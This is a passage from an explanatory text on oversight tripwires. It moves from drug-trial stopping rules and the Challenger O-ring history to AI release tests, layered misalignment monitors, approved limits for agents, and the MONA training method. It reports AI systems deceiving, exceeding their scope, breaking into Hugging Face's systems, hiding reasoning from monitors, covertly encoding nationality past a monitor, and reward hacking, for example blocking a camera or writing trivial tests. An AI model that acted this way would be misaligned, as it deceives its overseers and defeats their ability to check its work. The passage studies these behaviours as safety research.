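2.04 × √(5/k)

standard errors. That is 4.56 at the first look, which chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and 2.04 at the last, only slightly stricter than the 1.96 for a single test. The boundary starts strict because early results rest on few patients and swing widely. Starting strict also leaves the final test almost as sensitive as if nobody had looked earlier.

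A strict stopping boundary suits a committee deciding whether a drug works, since stopping early on a fluke could put a useless treatment on the market. If patients on the drug seem to be dying more often, the committee may reasonably use a looser boundary and accept more false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who watches a dashboard. Suppose a hospital adopts an AI agent's new operating schedule, tests the accumulated cancellation figures every week at the 5% level, and plans to return to the old schedule at the first significant difference. Over 20 weeks, it has about a 25% chance of switching back even if the new schedule makes no difference. Staff who have seen a few of these false alarms may begin to discount real ones too.

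### How a warning became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and again after several later flights.

Before the Challenger accident, the space shuttle had come back safely each time its O-rings eroded, and managers came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with about three times the damage seen in flight, which managers called a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that a safety factor describes how much more than its expected load a part can take without any damage. The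 rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand the joint.

NASA had a formal tripwire before the Challenger accident. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that one booster O-ring had failed and that gas had damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA's manager for the boosters placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to the accident. The threshold was clear and the engineers had correctly identified the damage, but the person who could waive the constraint was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule.

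On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather, because the worst leak of gas past a ring had followed the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged this thin evidence, and the manufacturer's management withdrew the advice. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The Rennes trial also went on unless someone could show that the drug was to blame.

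In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and that each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. Her account is more troubling than one of recklessness, because careful people could do the same. It is also easy to pick out the right warning afterwards. Shuttles had many other known faults that never destroyed one, and NASA would never have flown if it had grounded them for every anomaly.

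A board can at least make reinterpretation harder. It can require that any change to a threshold apply only to the next stage, and that someone with no stake in the schedule approve it. It can also compare each reading with the original design instead of the last flight.

### Release standards for AI models

AI developers use a similar tripwire when they make a model's release depend on test results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra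 Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions.

It makes sense to test these before release because an approver's other safeguards depend on them. Approved limits achieve little if the agent oversteps them, and a hurried reviewer relies on the agent's own report.

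The decision is good evidence that a release standard can stop a product its maker wanted to sell. It is weaker evidence that the standard catches most unsafe models, because outsiders cannot count the unsafe models that passed. Some may have passed because they recognised the tests.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also carries the risk that NASA ran with the O-rings. If a developer accepts scores up to two points below the last model's, the score could fall ten points over five releases without any release failing. A fixed minimum score would prevent this, though the developer would have to update the tests as models become more capable.

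A release standard also protects only people outside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In its account of the model's development, OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and used the time to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

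OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. At each stage, the company that loses money by stopping also decides whether to stop. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company will sometimes stop, but NASA's booster manager also ordered stops to launches, and those existed only on paper.

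### Monitoring agents as they work

A release test takes place before the work, so it can't stop an agent that goes wrong halfway through a task. A developer also needs a monitor that reads what the agent is doing and can halt it. Claude Code's auto mode has a simple version, which hands decisions back to a person after repeatedly blocking the agent's actions.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its present system for reading models' written reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. The estimate comes from the company that built the monitor, and it assumes that the security team would have acted on the alert. Still, a day is much longer than the single night in Rennes between the first man's hospital admission and the next dose.

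*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the detection system OpenAI now uses internally. The first layer is a set of probes that read the model's internal activity. The layers above it are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

Layers are useful because harmful actions are rare and people have limited time for review. Suppose each of the four automated layers checks only what the layer below flagged, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless activity it checks. If the layers' errors are independent, people would have to review only one in 10,000 harmless cases (0.1⁴). But if each layer flags only 95% of the harmful cases it checks, about 81% of all harmful cases (0.95⁴) would reach a person. Adding a layer to such a chain reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the layers tend to miss the same harmful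 cases, the chain misses fewer in total, but if they also tend to flag the same harmless cases, more false alarms reach people.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. The incidents and attacks can give a catch rate only for the kinds of harm they include. Auditing the traffic can turn up other kinds.

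OpenAI also offers developers a monitor for agents built on its models. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, it checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. A flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

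Stopping first and judging afterwards is the reverse of what happened in Rennes, and it is affordable because a paused agent can usually resume with little lost. However, this monitor works asynchronously, which means that the agent doesn't wait for its verdict. The harm done before a halt is roughly

rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

If an agent sends 200 wrong messages an hour to a hospital's patients, and it takes 15 minutes to notice and stop it, 50 will have gone out. A monitor that relies on human review can cut short an intrusion that unfolds over a day, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

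Developers also have to be careful how they use the flags, because training a model to avoid them may teach it to hide the flagged behaviour rather than stop it.

### Harms that nobody listed

Every tripwire in this section depends on a measurement chosen in advance. If a laboratory measures only liver enzymes, its stopping rule will not halt tests of a compound that damages the kidneys but not the liver. Lowering the threshold would make no difference, since enzyme levels would stay normal.

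OpenAI ran into this problem with an unreleased model that its own staff were using. In the company's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. People discovered these gaps only by watching the model work. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, and restored access under monitoring. New evaluations cover only the gaps already found, so the next unwanted behavior may also appear first in use.

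Drug researchers partly solve this problem by measuring things that many different harms would disturb. Besides tests for expected reactions, the European Medicines Agency wants routine checks of vital signs, heart tracings, breathing, blood and the nervous system, along with a physical examination and an interview. It says these checks are meant to detect effects unrelated to the drug's known properties. An interview can reveal double vision, for example, even if nobody predicted it, but the trial still needs a rule that obliges somebody to act on what the volunteer reports.

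OpenAI has tried using people's reactions as a broad measure of this sort for AI systems. In work from January 2026, it had reasoning models read real conversations for signs that the AI had failed to help. A user who rephrases the same request three times may be giving such a sign without realising it. The method can find failures that nobody had thought to list, and the reasoning models can then diagnose what went wrong.

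This measure works only if the person who reacts is the person affected. The stranger whom Andrew's agent removed from the gym's waiting list was not in the conversation. A user who is pleased with a wrong answer also gives no sign of the failure, as with the fruit-fly analysis that at first looked like a success. Because the reaction comes after the failure, the measure is better for finding new things to monitor than for preventing the first harm.

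An approver who can't follow an agent's strategy can still choose broad measures of its effects. For a hospital's new operating theatre schedule, these might include unplanned overnight stays, staff overtime and complaints, as well as the cancellations the schedule is meant to reduce. The figures should come from the hospital's own records, so that the agent doesn't control them.

Monitoring broadly also brings more false alarms. If a hospital tracks 20 unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lowering each measure's chance to 0.25% brings the total back to about 5%, but makes real problems much harder to detect. If a problem raised one measure by two standard deviations (twice the typical size of its random variation), the looser threshold would catch it about 64% of the time and the stricter one about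 21%.

One way to ease this trade-off is to attach different responses to different thresholds. If a rise passes the loose threshold, someone could inspect the theatres that afternoon, and if it passes the strict one, the hospital could return to the old schedule until the review is over. A patient death that might be due to the schedule should halt it even without statistical evidence, as a single serious reaction now halts a first trial in healthy volunteers.

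## Approving limits in place of a plan

A hospital manager who cannot judge an AI agent's new operating schedule may still know what limits any schedule should meet. For example, no surgeon should operate for more than ten hours a day, and overtime spending should stay below a fixed sum. The manager can approve limits like these instead of the schedule itself. The agent may then change the schedule freely within them, but must request an amendment before exceeding them.

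To approve a plan, an approver judges one course of action. To approve limits, they have to decide whether they could accept the worst course of action that the limits allow. This is easiest when the limits cap the total loss. If an agent may take at most n actions, and no action can lose more than h, then

total loss ≤ n × h.

An agent that may place 20 orders of up to £50 each can waste at most £1,000, and the approver can be sure of that without knowing what it will order. But this limits only spending, so the agent could still order something dangerous.

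### Drug trials that adapt

In an adaptive trial, researchers use early results to choose later doses, so they cannot list every dose when they ask for approval. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline, a company may leave later doses open if the protocol contains criteria for choosing them. The protocol for BIA 10-2474 also left the repeated doses open, but did little to limit the companies' choice.

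A company that wants to go beyond its protocol must apply for a substantial amendment, which outside reviewers have to approve:

| Subject | What the company may decide alone | What needs an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Next dose | A change that follows the protocol's criteria | A change the criteria do not cover |
| Exposure | Anything up to the maximum for that part of the trial | Anything above it, even if all results so far look safe |
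| Extra groups | Optional groups that the protocol describes | Any others |
| Safety checks | New timing within the stated range | New timing outside it |

Exposure is how much of the drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there. It is usually a better limit than dose, because two people can clear the same dose at very different speeds. Companies should compare the limit with the highest exposure in any one person, not the group's average. Suppose the limit for the lung compound is 100 units, and six patients reach 60, 60, 65, 70, 70 and 110. The average is 72.5, which is under the limit, but one patient has exceeded it.

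A protocol needs a maximum dose as well as a limit on each increase. Without a maximum, a company allowed to triple the dose from one group to the next could reach 243 times the first dose after five increases.

By the time a trial reaches its ceiling, the company may have good evidence that a higher dose would be safe. It still has to apply for an amendment, but the reviewers can look at results from people, which did not exist when they approved the trial. Requiring an amendment therefore lets them make the hardest part of the decision when they know more.

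*EUFEMED London Conference 2017* (Van Bortel, Sourgens and colleagues, 2018) reports a talk by Jorg Taubel of Richmond Pharmacology, who compared such limits to the boundaries of a playing field, within which researchers can respond to events while a safety committee watches. Taubel said that adaptive trials were safer, quicker and cheaper than traditional ones. The conference report gives no figures to support this, and his company runs early trials.

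### Medical software that changes after approval

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. That suits a hip implant better than software whose maker wants to retrain it on new data every year. A significant change normally needs a new application, but with a predetermined change control plan, the maker can get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell the device.

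Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. It also describes how it will develop and test each one, which results would be good enough, and the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025, with the same components.

One of the agency's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version must detect real emergencies as well as the original, within a margin stated in the plan. If it does, the maker can release it without asking the agency again. The comparison is always with the original, so small losses cannot build up over many updates.

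Suppose the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. Although this ability is welcome, it falls outside the limits because the plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the maker would need a new application to market it.

The limits cover the method as well as the result. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to check it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it also needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too, which stops makers from loosening their own limits. If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the agency can have it seized.

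*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test.

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers think this may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, but do not know why so few makers use the plans. Part of the reason may be that the FDA had published only draft guidance until December 2024. Makers also have to know, before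 a device has been in use, what they will want to change. The count does not show whether devices with plans are safer.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If a promise of "improvements to accuracy" were enough, a provider could change almost anything.

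### An agent in a chemistry laboratory

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose measurements on a real instrument within limits that a researcher had approved only once. They work on self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines carry out much of the work.

The chemists wanted to find the best way to turn a simple compound, p-toluidine, into a dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidising treatments at four strengths each, with four control samples, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared the 28 samples by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. The agent's main job was to choose which wells to measure and in what order, and to interpret the results. For each measurement, the instrument drew a tiny amount from one well, separated its ingredients and helped identify them by their mass.

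The agent drafted the limits from the researcher's request. They covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument's settings, the size and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. The researcher saw these on one card and approved them, then separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose wells without asking, but it had no direct control of the instrument. Software checked each request against the limits, and other software on the instrument's computer checked that the instrument was free and the method was approved. Each time a result arrived, a background program started the agent again to record the result and choose the next well.

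The agent made 20 injections under this approval. In the longest period without a message from a researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength made the most dye. The best wells of the next three treatments produced about 7–8% as much. A separate analysis with the instrument maker's software also ranked this permanganate treatment first, and three chemists agreed that the agent had identified the dye correctly.

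Over the campaign, the checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent tried to create a campaign that already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission | 1 |

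Most of these refusals prevented waste or a collision between users. Only the last concerned the agent's authority, and the agent responded by posting its request for the researcher to see. None of the 12 involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or a spent budget, and nobody used the emergency stop. The agent did useful work inside its limits, but the campaign provides little evidence of how well those limits would restrain an agent that tried to exceed them.

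### How the limit changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign's record without a second approval.

In this case the change did no harm. It came from the person who had set the limit, and the agent used exactly 20 injections anyway. But the laboratory's other checks rely on that record. If someone can change it without approval, the checks will enforce whatever number that person enters. Unlike Sakana AI's research agent, Liu and colleagues' agent had no permission to change its own limits, so the gap was in the controls on people.

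People are likely to bypass a limit if they have no quick way to change it, especially if they can see that the change is harmless. An amendment procedure therefore has to be fast enough for ordinary requests. It also helps if the software records the old limit, the new one, and who approved the change.

### A budget can change the strategy

Because the agent measured every well, the real campaign could not show whether it would choose well on a tight budget. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the same agent, based on Claude Opus 5, with a simulated instrument. When the agent chose a well, the simulator returned the measurement already on file. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with limits of between 1 and 28 injections. These were the results for the lower limits:

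| Limit on injections | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. Measuring the 28 wells in random order would reach the best one at injection 14.5 on average. But random choice is easy to beat, because the plate had one treatment per row, in order of strength, and a simple rule could also have used that pattern. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with such a rule or with standard optimisation software.

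When the limit was high enough to cover the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order, although it had been instructed to minimise injections. It reached the best well only at its 21st injection, later than the average for a random order. Only one campaign had this limit, so the result may be due to chance. If the pattern holds, an approver who sets a generous budget to be helpful may get a slower search. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert set the budget deliberately and say whether the aim is a quick answer or a complete survey.

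### Rules that users write for themselves

Many people who use agents at home set limits without an institution's help. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, the assistant that Andrew used to book his gym classes. Users' concerns clustered around the conditions they set before a task, such as what the agent could reach, what it could cost and when it had to ask. Users got what they cared about in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People often post because something has gone wrong, so these rates may not be typical.

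In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such limits in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

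One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The 35 people in the rules group faced 245 unrequested actions in total:

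| The user's rule | Unrequested actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule sets no limit, since it only postpones the decision until the agent proposes an action. When asked, participants usually said yes, approving 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Prompt fatigue does not obviously explain the difference, because the rules group answered about 11 requests per person instead of 18. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, but the experiment cannot show why they approved more.

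Some of the indecision was reasonable, because "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, while "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass purchase. But every action that read private information went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all of them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 chose that rule, though they could not have known how it would turn out when they wrote their rules.

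The simulation lasted one day and had no real consequences. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave a similar result. The broad categories may partly explain the weak protection. Yan suggests narrower rules based on a user's decisions. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, for example, the software could offer to allow those messages and keep asking about new recipients.

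### What limits miss

A limit stated in words, such as "never delete anything", also protects a user only if the software recognises which of the agent's tools can do what it forbids. Yan had an AI model sort 120 tools from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult cases. In the experiment with users, Yan had sorted the actions in advance, so these errors did not affect the result.

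An agent can also cause harm while staying within the limits. The checks in Liu and colleagues' laboratory control which requests reach the instrument, but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. That was acceptable when people had already prepared the plate, but they next want the agent to choose which reactions to prepare. Suppose a chemist gave it a list of permitted ingredients that included bleach and an acid, each in a safe quantity. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, but checking each ingredient and its quantity would not reveal the danger. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate system that assesses chemical hazards before anyone approves the limits.

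The person who writes the limits may also fail to imagine the strategy. Suppose the hospital manager, expecting only occasional delays, lets the agent postpone any operation by up to seven days. The agent finds that the theatres run most smoothly if the most complicated operations, which often overrun, wait until next week. The following week it finds the same thing and postpones them again. No single postponement exceeds seven days, but some patients never have their operation. A limit on the total delay would have prevented this, just as a ceiling on exposure stops a drug company from raising the dose indefinitely.

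A list of what the agent may do gives better protection against such surprises than a list of what it may not do. In the laboratory, the agent could measure only registered wells by an approved method, so even an unforeseen strategy would have consisted of ordinary measurements. A list of prohibitions allows anything it omits. In Yan's experiment, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The assigned tasks required all five, so no harm followed. Yan's working software instead asks the user when no rule applies.

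A list of permitted actions also excludes good ideas nobody had thought of, as with the alarm software that learned to predict emergencies. The proposer then has to request an amendment, and the approver has to judge an unfamiliar idea after all. But the approver needs to judge only the part that goes beyond the limits, and by then has some results from the work done within them.

Before the work begins, the manager can look for gaps in the limits by asking colleagues or another AI system to find the most harmful schedule the limits permit. If that schedule never gives a patient an operation, the manager can add a limit on total delay. The limits may still have gaps even if the search finds nothing, because the searchers may have missed the same possibilities as the manager.

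## Training AI agents on approval instead of outcomes

A hospital manager can stop an agent from postponing the same operation every week only if she or a colleague has anticipated that trick. She would have fewer tricks to anticipate if the agent had no reason to look for them. Some researchers therefore want to change what an agent learns in training, before anyone has to approve its plans or set its limits.

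Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a person or program gives its actions a score called the reward, and training makes actions that led to a high reward more likely. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the task. An early action also gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a chess program can learn to give up a piece now and win forty moves later. The same process can teach an agent strategies that score well for reasons its overseer doesn't understand, and some of these are ways to cheat.

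### Cheats that take several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward hacking that takes one action, such as flattering a user, from reward hacking that takes several. In the second kind, at least two of the actions are necessary, and neither would earn the reward alone.

Suppose a hospital rewards its scheduling agent each week for a low number of cancelled operations. In the first week, the agent changes the booking form so that staff record most cancellations as "changes requested by the patient". In later weeks, it cancels inconvenient operations. An overseer who checks the form and the weekly figures separately may find nothing wrong, because the change to the form looks like tidying up and the figures look excellent.

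Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward so that it no longer encourages the bad behaviour, which works only if somebody notices it. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area under a spotlight. Much research tries to widen the spotlight by helping people judge more of what an agent does. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose training the agent so that it has no incentive to use strategies that experts cannot understand.

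### Training against a monitor

A simpler remedy is to have a monitor look for cheating during training and subtract reward when it finds any. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second AI model could catch models cheating by reading their written reasoning. When OpenAI penalised the incriminating thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models hid their intentions.

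This can happen without any scheming. Suppose an agent cheats in two ways, equally often, and the monitor detects only one of them. The agent gives up that one because it is penalised, and may use the other more. The monitor's catch rate falls from 50% to zero, so the agent appears to have stopped cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites several studies in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour persisted.

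Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on three tasks that it could cheat at, using monitors to penalise cheating. The model often learned to evade even monitors that had been accurate before training began. Accuracy mattered less than whether a monitor's mistakes followed a pattern the model could learn. Better monitor designs reduced cheating, in some cases to its level before training.

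OpenAI suggested penalising only what a model does, not its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays honest enough to monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* argues that this is not a complete solution, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to predict which rewards will make reasoning harder to monitor, namely those that conflict with the reasoning the task needs. A penalty for length, for example, can push a model into abbreviations that no reader can interpret. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training for readable reasoning without including any monitor's verdict in the reward, so that the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade, though the paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee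 this.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their proposal doesn't depend on detecting cheating.

### From approval to step-by-step feedback

The idea goes back to 2014, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each option if she thought about it at length, and takes the option with the highest estimate. It doesn't choose an action because of a result she can't foresee.

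An agent that tries to get a good rating at the end of a task can succeed by deceiving the overseer. If the overseer instead judges the plan as she is now, before any deception, she will reject a plan to deceive her. Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person he admires values honesty. He would love that person's praise but would not lie to get it, because he can imagine what the person would think of the lie.

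Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI later tested a related idea on mathematics problems by giving feedback on each step of a solution instead of only the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two kinds of feedback produced about the same share of wrong answers on primary-school problems. But among correct answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained purely on answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, but the first model's rate was at least three times the second's whether one rater's objection was enough (22.8% and 7.1%) or both raters had to agree (2.1% and 0.5%).

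In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human judgements of single solution steps to train a grader. For each problem on a hard test, the grader picked the solution it rated highest from many candidates, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, 72.9% of its picks were correct, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers. The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison is not quite fair, but step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether a model would learn to exploit it.

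*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit its flaws. Step feedback alone also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat over several steps. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier actions, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score at the end.

### Two objectives

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

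rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward now, the terms in brackets are the later rewards, E means their expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

rₜ + Aₜ.

Here Aₜ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent is short-sighted because its later rewards don't count. It can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

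Suppose the scheduling agent can either leave the booking form alone or change it, which costs a little time in the first week. The manager suspects nothing and expects the same later results from both:

| | Reward this week | Later rewards the agent would really collect | Manager's forecast | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the form | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Change the form | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | 9.9 | 5.9 |

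MONA favours the old form, whereas ordinary training favours the new one. The manager saw no reason to expect anything special from a new form, so the calculation left out the extra 4 that the agent could have collected, without her having to detect the cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of what affects what. They say that an agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's action can change its score by affecting that thing. In ordinary training, today's action can affect every later state and reward, and all those rewards count towards the score, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, an action can change the score only through its immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent that knows how to falsify next month's figures therefore gains nothing today by preparing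 to do it.

The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to make the overseer overrate a step. It also describes what the training rewards, which may differ from what the trained agent does.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks where they expected cheating. In each main comparison, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

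In the first task, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test and repeat it ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Every test was correct, and the program passed them all. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in training but did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, but MONA did not credit the test-writing step with the points the code later earned by passing them.

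The model was already so good at programming that the researchers had to instruct it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected the learning.

The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

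0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The MONA agent reached about this level. The ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible, yet the monitor almost never objected to its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had learned to pass the applicant's nationality to itself in a way the monitor missed.

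The agent probably didn't learn to hide the information because of the penalty. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still didn't mention it openly. The model had tended to avoid the subject before training, and the pressure to get the decision right was enough to make it convey nationality indirectly.

The third task was a computer game on a grid of sixteen squares. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. By first blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, the agent could score with both. The agent lost 0.01 points per move and a game lasted at most 50 moves, so the extra moves could never cancel out the second point. An agent that could look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which received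 forecasts based on honest play, pushed in one box and stopped.

These tasks are small. The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now long out of date, and its tasks had two steps each. The researchers also chose situations in which cheating was likely to appear. They had also built a series of auctions in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

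### Where the forecast comes from

MONA works only if the forecast doesn't depend on what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model that was not being trained, let it decide on the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval instead of a model's rating of the summary.

The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the other model to use nationality without being told to. The setup seems reasonable, since the agent no longer makes the final decision and can't coordinate with itself. But nobody had looked at such a summary and judged it useful, so the approval had become an outcome again, and the agent was rewarded for whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understood it.

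An overseer can make the forecast in several ways, which Farquhar and colleagues put in rough order of safety:

| Basis of the forecast | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
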